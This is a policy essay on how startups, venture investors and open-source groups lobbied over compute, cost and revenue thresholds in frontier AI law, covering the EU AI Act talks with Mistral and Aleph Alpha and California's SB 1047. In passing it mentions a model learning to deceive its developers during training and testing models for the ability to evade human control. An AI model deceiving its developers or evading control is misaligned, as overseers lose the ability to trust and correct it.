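# Startup and "Little Tech" Advocacy in the Design of Frontier AI Thresholds

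## Size thresholds in frontier AI law and who "Little Tech" is

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on companies that build the largest and most capable AI models of their time, known as frontier models. These duties usually include writing a safety plan, testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents to a public authority. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and members of the US Congress have drafted a federal one. All of them reserve at least their heaviest duties for developers above a certain size. Legislators have measured size by the amount of computation used to train a model, the money the developer spent on that computation, and the company's annual revenue.

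Which companies have duties under a frontier AI law depends on the test the law uses and the number set in that test. Venture capital investors, startup associations and open-source groups have lobbied over both. The best known of these advocates, the California venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, says it defends "Little Tech". The term means startups, as opposed to large firms that already lead the AI market, such as Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

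### Why these laws need a size test

A safety law with no lower limit would impose the same paperwork on a university research group as on Google. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in the month he vetoed the state's first frontier bill, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value on one measurable quantity. Other fields of law often use such rules. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual sales are exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties. A threshold spares organisations that lack the staff to comply, and it lets a regulator focus its limited attention on the few that matter most.

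Legislators use size as a stand-in for danger. In principle, a law could instead apply to any model that can help someone build a biological weapon, whoever trained it. Bommasani and colleagues see two practical problems with this approach. A developer learns how a model performs on tests for dangerous abilities only after training it, which is too late for duties about how to train it, and experts disagree on which tests to trust. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought the law into force.

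Few people dispute that the most advanced AI systems deserve their own category, but there is disagreement over where that category should begin. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the separate category as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government have mostly agreed.

### Compute thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold applies once training compute passes a set number, such as 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act or 10^26 in California's SB 53.

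Heim and Koessler (2024) made a careful early case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and the cloud company that supplies the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler proposed using the threshold only as a first filter. Models above it would get a closer look, and tests of their abilities would help determine which safeguards they needed.

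A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26. Its median projection was about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with scenarios ranging from 61 if progress disappoints to 528 in a boom. For the EU's lower threshold, GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. This growth is probably the best technical argument startups have against a fixed compute threshold, since a small firm can cross it within a few years without getting any closer to the frontier.

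Heim and Koessler pointed out that cheaper computing brings poorly funded developers over the compute threshold, which is a reason to raise it. They also noted that more efficient training methods let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it, so a single threshold cannot address both concerns.

Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does after training. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have built "reasoning" models that improve their answers by computing for longer during use, a stage known as inference. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini, a small version of o1, almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's 2024 bill but outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing threshold regimes, found none that attaches a duty to inference.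 It also cites the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, who list ways to reach frontier abilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing model (train it further for a new purpose, usually with far less compute), reuse parts of other models, expand a model, or use large amounts of compute for inference.

Regulators must also decide which computation counts toward a threshold. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised them to count only pre-training, the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. A year later, however, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20% of a model's training compute. The EU's text counts all computation used to enhance a model before release, including the generation of synthetic training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025)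 warns that developers can game the system by omitting substantial parts of the work if they are allowed to leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of a run. The accounting rule may determine whether a company near the threshold is covered, but it makes no difference to companies far above or below it.

### Cost thresholds, and what 10^26 operations cost

A cost threshold applies once spending on training compute passes a set amount. California's vetoed SB 1047 is the standard example. Critics objected that as computing prices fell, more and more ordinary models would cross the bill's compute threshold, and an amendment added a second condition requiring the compute to cost at least $100 million.

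We can roughly convert between the two units by assuming that one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for the whole run and rents for $2 an hour. The assumed speed is a little above the 3.12 × 10^14 that Heim and Koessler give as the rated speed of Nvidia's A100 chip, and well below the rated peak of its successor, the H100.

- 10^26 operations ÷ 4 × 10^14 operations per second = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
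- 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 70 million chip-hours
- 70 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $140 million

Reaching the 10^26 threshold takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The EU's threshold of 10^25 takes a tenth of that, about 7 million chip-hours or $14 million, which a well-funded startup can raise without much difficulty. Only the few startups that raise billions of dollars can afford to reach 10^26.

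The dollar figure depends on the rental price, and estimates of that price vary. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a 2026 median of $1.60 an hour for a group of chips from 2020 to 2023 that includes the H100. At that price the run costs about $111 million. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, published on the site of a company that rents out chips, cites a market median near $3.39, which would make the cost about $235 million. Renters buying tens of millions of hours would presumably pay less than the posted rate.

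At any price above about $1.44 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations on these assumptions costs more than $100 million. Adding a $100 million floor to a 10^26 threshold therefore exempts almost no one at first. Smaller developers would benefit later, when the same amount of computation costs less. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 40%. Newer chips do more work per hour, though, so the price per operation can fall even while the hourly price rises.

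A cost test also has gaps. It ignores salaries and data, and a law has to say whose prices apply when a developer owns its chips instead of renting them. Bommasani and colleagues preferred training compute among the cost-type measures because they thought monetary cost was hard to compare across developers. A cost test also misses cheap models that get their abilities from expensive ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

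### Revenue thresholds

A revenue threshold applies once a company's annual revenue passes a set amount. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. Revenue measures whether a company can afford lawyers, auditors and safety staff. Companies already record their revenue, and changes in training techniques cannot make the measure obsolete, but it provides no information about the model.

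Bommasani and colleagues advised against generic tests of company size for this reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build an influential and possibly risky model, and a test based only on company size would also cover large firms in other industries that are merely trying out AI. Combining a revenue threshold with a compute threshold mostly fixes the second problem, since a bank that has never trained a frontier model would not be covered. But a laboratory with a frontier model, billions of dollars from investors and few sales would still fall below the revenue threshold.

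Yet the same report accepts a revenue or head-count test when the exemption is meant to encourage young companies. Much of the argument over revenue thresholds is about the law's purpose, because they are a sensible way to shelter startups but a poor way to reach every dangerous model.

As a middle option, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a threshold based on a company's spending on AI research and development. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on it in the previous year or plans to in the current one. This would cover well-funded labs with no sales while still excluding small firms. They also expect it to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do.

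### The advocates

Venture investors have been the most vocal advocates for Little Tech. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator, a startup accelerator that takes small stakes in very young companies, both use the term and profit when startups grow.

Startup coalitions such as Engine in the United States and Allied for Startups in Europe lobby on behalf of many small companies. A large share of those companies build products on models that others trained.

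Open-source groups defend open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These groups include EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that published its Pythia models in full, and Hugging Face, whose website hosts models that others release.

The interests of these groups only partly overlap. Meta, a large incumbent, has also released open-weight models, so a clause that protects open models does not necessarily protect small companies.

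### The Little Tech doctrine

The founding text is *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), a manifesto published in July by the two founders of a16z. Andreessen and Horowitz argue that American technological leadership has always depended on startups, whose only advantage over established companies is that they start from scratch. They add that incumbents can turn government against new rivals, and so they call bad government policies "the #1 threat to Little Tech". They promise to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party.

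They mean regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape rules to their own advantage. For instance, a large company may welcome an expensive rule because it can spread the cost over a big business and a small rival cannot.

As evidence, Andreessen and Horowitz cite American productivity growth, which is lower now than before the 1970s despite the computer and the internet. Slow productivity growth has many possible explanations, so the figure alone cannot show that captured regulation is the cause. The claim about compliance costs is stronger, since fixed costs do weigh more on small firms. How far it applies to frontier AI laws depends on whether their thresholds cover small firms.

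The firm applied this general suspicion to AI by arguing that the law should regulate its use, not its development. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), by a16z's head of AI policy, compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes people who hurt someone with a hammer but leaves hammer makers alone. Similarly, Perault says, governments never burdened the internet's basic protocols with regulation and instead held people responsible for what they did online. He argues that using AI to commit fraud or discriminate is already illegal, so prosecutors need money and training more than new statutes. In his account, rules for model developers would add legal costs to the cost of chips and talent, and leave consumers with models from a few large companies.

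Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to spare startups, but they think regulating AI's use would burden them more than regulating its development, because laws about use apply to everyone who uses AI. Their example is Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill on automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. As they read its broad wording, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm chose who saw the post. They also argue that some of the worst risks, such as a model learning to deceive its developers, arise during training, before rules about use apply. The hammer comparison fails here because a hammer has no properties that its maker could overlook and its user could not detect.

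A threshold also takes most of the force out of Perault's argument about legal costs, because startups avoid those costs if only companies with very large budgets carry the duties. His concern about indirect effects remains. In the a16z podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault and two colleagues contend that development rules are hard to define and easy to evade, and that uncertainty about them already discourages companies from releasing open models. A startup that builds on such models could lose its supply of them even if the law doesn't apply to it.

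Support for open models is a firm part of the Little Tech position for this reason. In a joint statement with Microsoft later in 2024, a16z credited open-source models with narrowing the power gap between major institutions and "scrappy upstarts". *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) covers the rule about harmful use, "how to keep open source open", and the division of labour between Washington and the states.

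a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* gives the fullest statement of that division. It proposes that Congress write the rules for model development, on the ground that models cross state lines, and that states keep the power to punish harmful uses within their borders. Under this plan, the state laws most exposed to preemption (displacement by a federal law on the same matter) would be the frontier safety statutes, because they regulate developers.

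The roadmap would place some duties on developers. A federal technical office would test models for national security risks, including help with chemical or biological attacks and the ability to evade human control. Developers of base models would also publish who built the model, when, for what uses, in which languages and under what licence, but they would not have to publish a safety plan or test results. "Less powerful models" would be exempt even from this disclosure. So a16z, too, wants to treat powerful models differently from the rest, but the roadmap offers no way to measure power.

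### Two readings of the advocacy

One view accepts the advocates' account that startups and open-source developers are real challengers to the incumbents, that they have few lobbyists of their own, and that a badly drawn threshold could burden them before they have a product to sell. On this view, the investors and associations speak for groups that legislators would otherwise not hear from, and their pressure makes the laws more accurate.

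On the other reading, small companies are a useful public face for a campaign whose main effect is to weaken the rules for large ones. Its proponents point out that only a handful of firms can afford a frontier training run, and that the investors behind the campaign also own shares in some of them. This reading doesn't require the advocates to be insincere, since a venture firm can believe in startups and still press for a change that mainly benefits a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

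If advocates speak for challengers, they would likely ask for thresholds that exclude small developers, and their opposition would likely fade once they got them. If they are using small firms as cover for larger ones, their opposition would likely continue after a carve-out (a clause that exempts a class of developers from some or all duties) removed the small firms from the law, and later amendments would likely reduce the duties of the companies it still covers.

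## The EU AI Act: Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the rules for foundation models

The European Union passed the first major statute that sorts AI models by training compute, and two startups were heavily involved in the fight over it. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in April 2023, and the older German company Aleph Alpha both built large language models. They told their governments that the planned rules would keep Europe from competing with American firms. They wanted lawmakers to regulate applications of AI and not the underlying models, whoever built them, a much broader request than an exemption for startups.

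### The negotiation, June to December 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate AI according to its use. The proposal would ban some applications, put strict conditions on risky ones such as hiring software, and leave the rest mostly unregulated. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, lawmakers had to decide what to do about foundation models, which other developers can adapt to many tasks. The final Act calls them general-purpose AI models.

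The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. A new Article 28b would have made providers of foundation models account for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Providers of generative models would also have had to summarise the copyrighted material they trained on. The article had no size test, so Mistral would have had the same duties as Google.

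Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the Commission then began closed three-way talks, known as trilogues. By October they were considering a tier for "very capable foundation models", with outside vetting, independent audits and a duty to reduce risks. The Future Society, a think tank, counted about ten providers in this tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, credits the tiered proposal to the Parliament and Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency. The tiers were a clear improvement on the June text for startups behind the frontier, because the heaviest duties would fall on a handful of American companies.

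France opposed the proposal anyway, and Germany and Italy joined it. On 10 November, at a meeting of a Council technical committee, government representatives objected to any rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's side reportedly left two hours early. (Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* dates the meeting to 9 November.) Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German parliamentarian Axel Voss, recalled the walkout in an interview for IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* and said he would have put the Act's chances that Friday at "maybe 0% or 10%".

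In a joint paper a week later, the three governments proposed an alternative, "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reported that developers would publish technical data sheets with the results of bias studies and the model's intended uses, and that a European body would draw up guidelines. There would be no penalties at first. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), the governments would consider sanctions only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper analysis of what had gone wrong. A Parliament official told Euractiv the paper was "a declaration of war".

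According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023), the self-regulation proposed in the three governments' paper was to cover all AI providers "irrespective of size". The Parliament had suggested a code that would at first bind only the major providers, most of them American. Reuters, which saw the paper, reported that the governments rejected this because customers might trust small European providers less if the code left them out. So the governments that spoke for Europe's challengers rejected an exemption for them and asked for lighter rules for everyone. Google and OpenAI stood to gain at least as much from that as Mistral did.

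The joint paper's proposal would have hurt many other small companies. Bareis points out that it would have moved the costs of compliance and liability from model developers to the thousands of users, public agencies and smaller businesses that adapt their models. A startup that builds a medical product on someone else's model needs information from the developer to meet its own duties, and under the proposal it would have had to rely on data sheets that no regulator enforced. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, as model developers, stood to benefit from this shift.

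Negotiators settled the question in the first week of December. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported provisional terms under which the Commission would keep a list of models that pose a "systemic risk". The final Act has two levels:

| Level | Which models | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | All of them, with an exemption for some open models | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data |
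| Models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP of training compute | All of the above, plus model evaluations, risk reduction, reports of serious incidents and cybersecurity |

The compute threshold, in Article 51, is a presumption that either side can contest. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting it, and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, using criteria that include the number of business users, and it can change the threshold without a new law. Company size plays no part in the presumption. (The same figure became a matter of dispute in the United States in October 2026.)

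People close to the talks disagreed about who had won. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) called the result a major victory for the large technology companies. The deal dropped most of the binding duties that the Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights, and the group counted GPT-4 as the only model above the threshold at the time. RTÉ reported that Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, said it had been good "not to water down our ambition" on systemic-risk models despite lobbying by companies like Mistral. These accounts are compatible, because the Parliament gave up much of what it had wanted for ordinary foundation models but kept binding rules for the largest ones. That is roughly the outcome a startup below the frontier should have wanted.

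### How two startups reached their governments

Mistral had 22 employees when it challenged the AI Act. Its most important link to the French government was Cédric O, who had been secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of an inquiry at which he testified under oath, O was a co-founder and shareholder from April 2023, through his consulting firm, and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, written by a Corporate Europe Observatory researcher, says that Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office in the summer of 2023 with O in charge of EU relations.

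Mistral quickly gained access to senior policymakers. Just over two months after its founding, it met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act. President Emmanuel Macron also invited Mistral and Dust, another French AI startup, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that Macron had announced a policy based on something Polu had said the week before.

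O also helped start an open letter in which about 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" for firms that develop or use foundation models. The other initiators were René Obermann, chair of the aircraft maker Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the venture fund La Famiglia, which had invested in Mistral. O wrote separately that the provisions on foundation models "de facto" prohibited the emergence of European language models.

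Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made the fuller argument on X in November 2023. He compared a model to a programming language. Governments ban malware, he wrote, but do not regulate the language it is written in. He argued that if the law made application companies responsible for the safety of their products, they would demand trustworthy models, and developers would have to compete to supply them. This is close to the position that Andreessen Horowitz later built into its Little Tech agenda. O used the hammer comparison in 2026 and credited it to the French engineer Luc Julia. The weak point in Mensch's argument is that a small application company can demand safety information from a large supplier but has little power to insist.

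Aleph Alpha relied on its access to ministers. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 12 meetings between the company and German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, from June to November 2023. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the government's cabinet retreat that August. LobbyControl, a German watchdog, obtained papers in which the company argued that the law should cover only applications of AI models, and the German government took up the same position. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, called for "innovation-friendly regulation" after a summit with French and Italian officials in October.

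Most of this record comes from groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, so their judgement that the startups "tipped the scales" needs some caution. There is better evidence for the meetings, O's position and the governments' adoption of the argument than for the claim that lobbying led the governments to adopt it. France and Germany had their own reasons to want a domestic AI industry.

O told the inquiry that his positions had not changed "d'un iota" (one iota), and that the rules he objected to entered the text only in September 2023. Both claims are questionable. The open letter he helped organise had attacked the rules for foundation models before that date, and Corporate Europe Observatory quotes him calling for more regulation as a minister in 2022, even if that meant a different framework from America's.

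### The Microsoft partnership

On 26 February 2024, less than three months after the deal on the Act, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral. Microsoft invested €15 million, which would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round, and would offer Mistral's models through its Azure cloud service (Coulter, 2024, *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says*).

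Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, said the talk of European champions now seemed "a front for American-influenced big tech lobby". A French finance ministry official replied that the government had learned of the partnership only when the companies announced it. Mensch wrote that Mistral remained committed to being an independent European company and had "a reselling agreement with Microsoft".

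The evidence that the talks overlapped with the lobbying is a remark by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, that the investment had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, reported the remark and concluded that the companies were negotiating while Mistral lobbied to soften the law. That is likely but not certain, because Smith's phrase is consistent with talks that began in October or November and with talks that began in late December. The earlier start would mean that the talks overlapped with the most important weeks of the dispute. If they began in late December, they overlapped only with the final work on the text, which the member states approved on 2 February 2024.

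An overlap would also not show that Mistral lobbied on Microsoft's behalf, since a large company can benefit from a startup's campaign without directing it. The two companies' recorded positions were also different. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained through a freedom of information request, Microsoft wanted the Act to focus only on the most capable models. This would have placed the burden on Microsoft's partner OpenAI and spared Mistral. A few days later, Google asked negotiators to reject the top tier, which was much closer to Mistral's position. Bertuzzi had also reported that many people involved in the Act noticed the large companies' lobbying fade towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

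The sum was small next to the €105 million that Mistral had raised within four weeks of its founding. Britain's competition authority decided in May 2024 not to investigate the partnership, according to Fortune's *Microsoft partnership with France's Mistral AI won't face British antitrust probe* (2024). But the partnership weakened the argument that Europe needed light rules to stay independent of American companies, since Mistral now sold its models through one.

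### What open-source groups asked for

Open-source groups ran a separate campaign with a narrower aim. In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future published a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They accepted that the law should cover foundation models, but wanted the requirements to be proportionate and to take account of open development. They also asked lawmakers to define AI components clearly, to confirm that sharing components in public repositories does not by itself create legal duties, and to allow limited testing of research in real-world conditions. The Parliament's draft exempted open-source components, but not foundation models.

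The final Act gave them much of this. Under Article 53, a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. IRIS's *Mistral AI in Microsoft's Orbit* describes the EU's concessions to France and Germany as mainly about open source.

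The systemic-risk limit makes no difference to a nonprofit such as EleutherAI. Its largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and saw about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) in training. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

- 6 × (1.2 × 10^10 parameters) × (3 × 10^11 tokens) ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 1/460 of the systemic-risk threshold and below 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission's July 2025 guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose.

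The exemption for open models is of limited use to large companies. Meta reported training its Llama 3.1 405B model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. Meta's licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and the Commission's guidelines treat such restrictions as incompatible with the exemption. Of the concessions made in 2023, this one best suited the groups that asked for it.

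### Did the threshold reach Mistral?

Mistral very probably crossed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP with Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate rests on indirect evidence, such as the likely size of the computing cluster, because Mistral published little about the run. Mistral released the model under a research licence that barred commercial use without a separate agreement, so the open-source exemption would not have applied even if the model had been below the threshold.

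Mistral gave more detail about Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, which it trained on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 96 days, which is about as long as a frontier training run often lasts. Mistral Large 3 has a fully open licence, so whether it qualifies for the exemption depends on whether its training compute exceeded the threshold.

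By then the company had stopped describing the rules as a threat to itself. Mensch had already told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis had said that the current version was fine. Testifying in May 2026, O said the compute threshold was not a problem for a company like Mistral that had raised a lot of money, but was different for small companies entering the field. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Mensch had argued the day before that regulation favours large companies. He said Mistral was big enough to afford its compliance team of five, while a new founder would be afraid.

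The numbers partly support him. Five people are 0.5% of Mistral's current staff of 1,000, but they would have been nearly a quarter of the 22 it had in 2023. But the team also handles data protection and copyright law, so its cost can't all be attributed to the AI Act, let alone to the systemic-risk tier.

O, who was concerned about newcomers, told the inquiry that a good French startup can raise €10 million, €20 million or €30 million without much trouble. Either of the two larger sums would cover the roughly $14 million cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run, although the company would also have to pay for staff and failed experiments. He proposed attaching strong duties to risky applications, or to companies with very many users, as the EU's law on online platforms does. He also told the inquiry that a company must seek authorisation above the threshold, but the Act requires notification, not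 authorisation.

Lack of money has held back European developers more than the Act has. By January 2025, well-financed AI startups in Germany and Britain had "sputtered or stopped making major models", leaving Mistral almost alone, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began only that August. When the inquiry asked O what held European companies back, he named financing first. He also observed that Mistral was founded before the Act, and asked whether anyone could have founded it afterwards. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that there were many AI startups, but few of them train large models, so his question remains open.

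### The pause letter, the Code and the Omnibus

The dispute revived in early July 2025, when more than 45 business leaders asked the Commission for a two-year "clock stop" on the duties for general-purpose models, due to start that August, and those for high-risk applications, due to start a year later. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) lists the founders of Mistral and of Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, among the signatories, along with Mercedes-Benz, Siemens Energy and Lufthansa. General Catalyst, an American venture firm, had brought the group together. It had led Mistral's 2024 funding round and merged with La Famiglia, the fund whose founding partner helped start the 2023 letter.

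Some complaints had little to do with company size. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company, told Sifted that his company was comfortable with 90% of the Act. He objected that nobody could define the "substantial modification" that turns a user of an AI system into its provider, and that 27 national regulators read the law differently. He also worried that European firms would lose access to American models if OpenAI and others left. Later that month, the Commission partly addressed his first objection with guidelines for models. They treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and few startups that fine-tune a large model use nearly that much.

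The Commission refused the pause, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Mistral announced on 10 July, a week after the letter, that it would sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance for developers. Signing was a significant concession because the Code includes a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of the Code.

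Under the Act, reporting commitments should reflect a company's size and capacity, so the Code allows exemptions from some of them for smaller firms. These firms can also ask the EU's AI Office for help meeting the model evaluation requirements. But a small company with a model above the threshold still has to assess and reduce the model's risks. Large companies had much more influence over the drafting, according to a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that Big Tech had "structural advantages from early on" (quoted in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*).

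The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, later granted much of the other half of the request. The part on AI came into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones the duties for high-risk applications to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The delay applies to companies of every size, so it benefits Siemens Energy as well as the startups. O, whose new company sells educational AI products to parents, told the inquiry that he regretted the delay, particularly for products aimed at children, although the rules would not help his business. In this respect he has kept to the principle of regulating uses.

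The relief aimed at smaller firms is more modest. The Act already gave small and medium-sized companies (fewer than 250 employees) simpler technical documentation for high-risk systems and lower maximum fines. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending these benefits to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in revenue or €129 million in assets. The proposal left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. Mistral, with 1,000 employees, is too large for either category.

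## SB 1047: would California's 2024 bill have covered startups?

California's SB 1047 had a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU AI Act's, and from June 2024 it also had a cost threshold of $100 million. It was therefore less likely than the AI Act to cover startups. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz still campaigned against it, arguing that it would burden startups and might send their founders to prison. Most of these claims did not match the bill's wording at the time. A few were right, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, also overstated parts of his defence.

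### What the bill covered

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, after publishing an outline the previous September. Three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored it. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to the law firm Orrick (2024).

Startups had some reason to worry about the Senate's version, which covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test had no minimum cost, so as training methods became more efficient, a small company might eventually have built such a model cheaply and come under the bill. A developer well behind the frontier could claim an exemption, but only by certifying that its model had no hazardous capability.

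Wiener removed the performance route on 5 June and added the $100 million condition. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows the old and new wording together. Developers would calculate the cost from average cloud prices, and the $100 million threshold would rise with inflation from 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought the change had badly weakened it. He wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that, in effect, "the 10^26 requirement is dead", because the price of that much compute would soon fall below $100 million. He cited rough estimates of $70 million, or $110 million on older chips.

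The bill changed twice more before it reached the governor:

| Version (2024) | Test for a newly trained model | Who could change the test | Annual certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, May | More than 10^26 FLOP, or performance similar to a 2024 model of that size | The legislature | Under penalty of perjury |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of compute | The legislature | Under penalty of perjury |
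| Assembly privacy committee, June | Same | From 2027, a new Frontier Model Division for the FLOP figure; the legislature for the dollar figure | Under penalty of perjury |
| 15 August | Same | From 2027, the Government Operations Agency for the FLOP figure; the legislature for the dollar figure | No perjury penalty |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the bill's requirements for developers in its analysis of 18 June. Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol naming the tests it would run. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model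 if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor.

The bill would have let the state fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of building the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that only just met the cost threshold, the maximum fines would have been roughly $10 million and $30 million. These are large sums for a startup, so it matters whether the bill could have covered any.

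### The founders' letter and the risk of prison

Y Combinator published its letter, signed by more than 140 AI startup founders, on 21 June, shortly before Andreessen and Horowitz published their manifesto on the Little Tech agenda. Luther Lowe, the firm's head of public policy, said in Politico's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) that the letter had taken less than 48 hours and represented "the voice of 'Little Tech' in California". About half of the young companies Y Combinator supported were working on AI. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that the signatories included firms in healthcare and finance, which seem much more likely to build on a frontier model than to train one.

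According to ITPro, the letter's main complaints were that developers should not be liable when others misuse their models, that a fixed FLOP figure would soon become arbitrary, that the duty to be able to shut a model down could act as a ban on open-source AI, and that the bill's terms were so vague that judges could read them however they liked. The founders also warned that the bill could extend to "pedestrian software" such as Google's search algorithm.

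Wiener (2024) replied in an open letter on 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that a court would not extend the bill to ordinary software because the two numerical thresholds excluded it. He was right about this. Vague wording elsewhere in the bill could cause problems for the companies it covered, but it could not extend the bill to a company that spent a few million dollars on compute.

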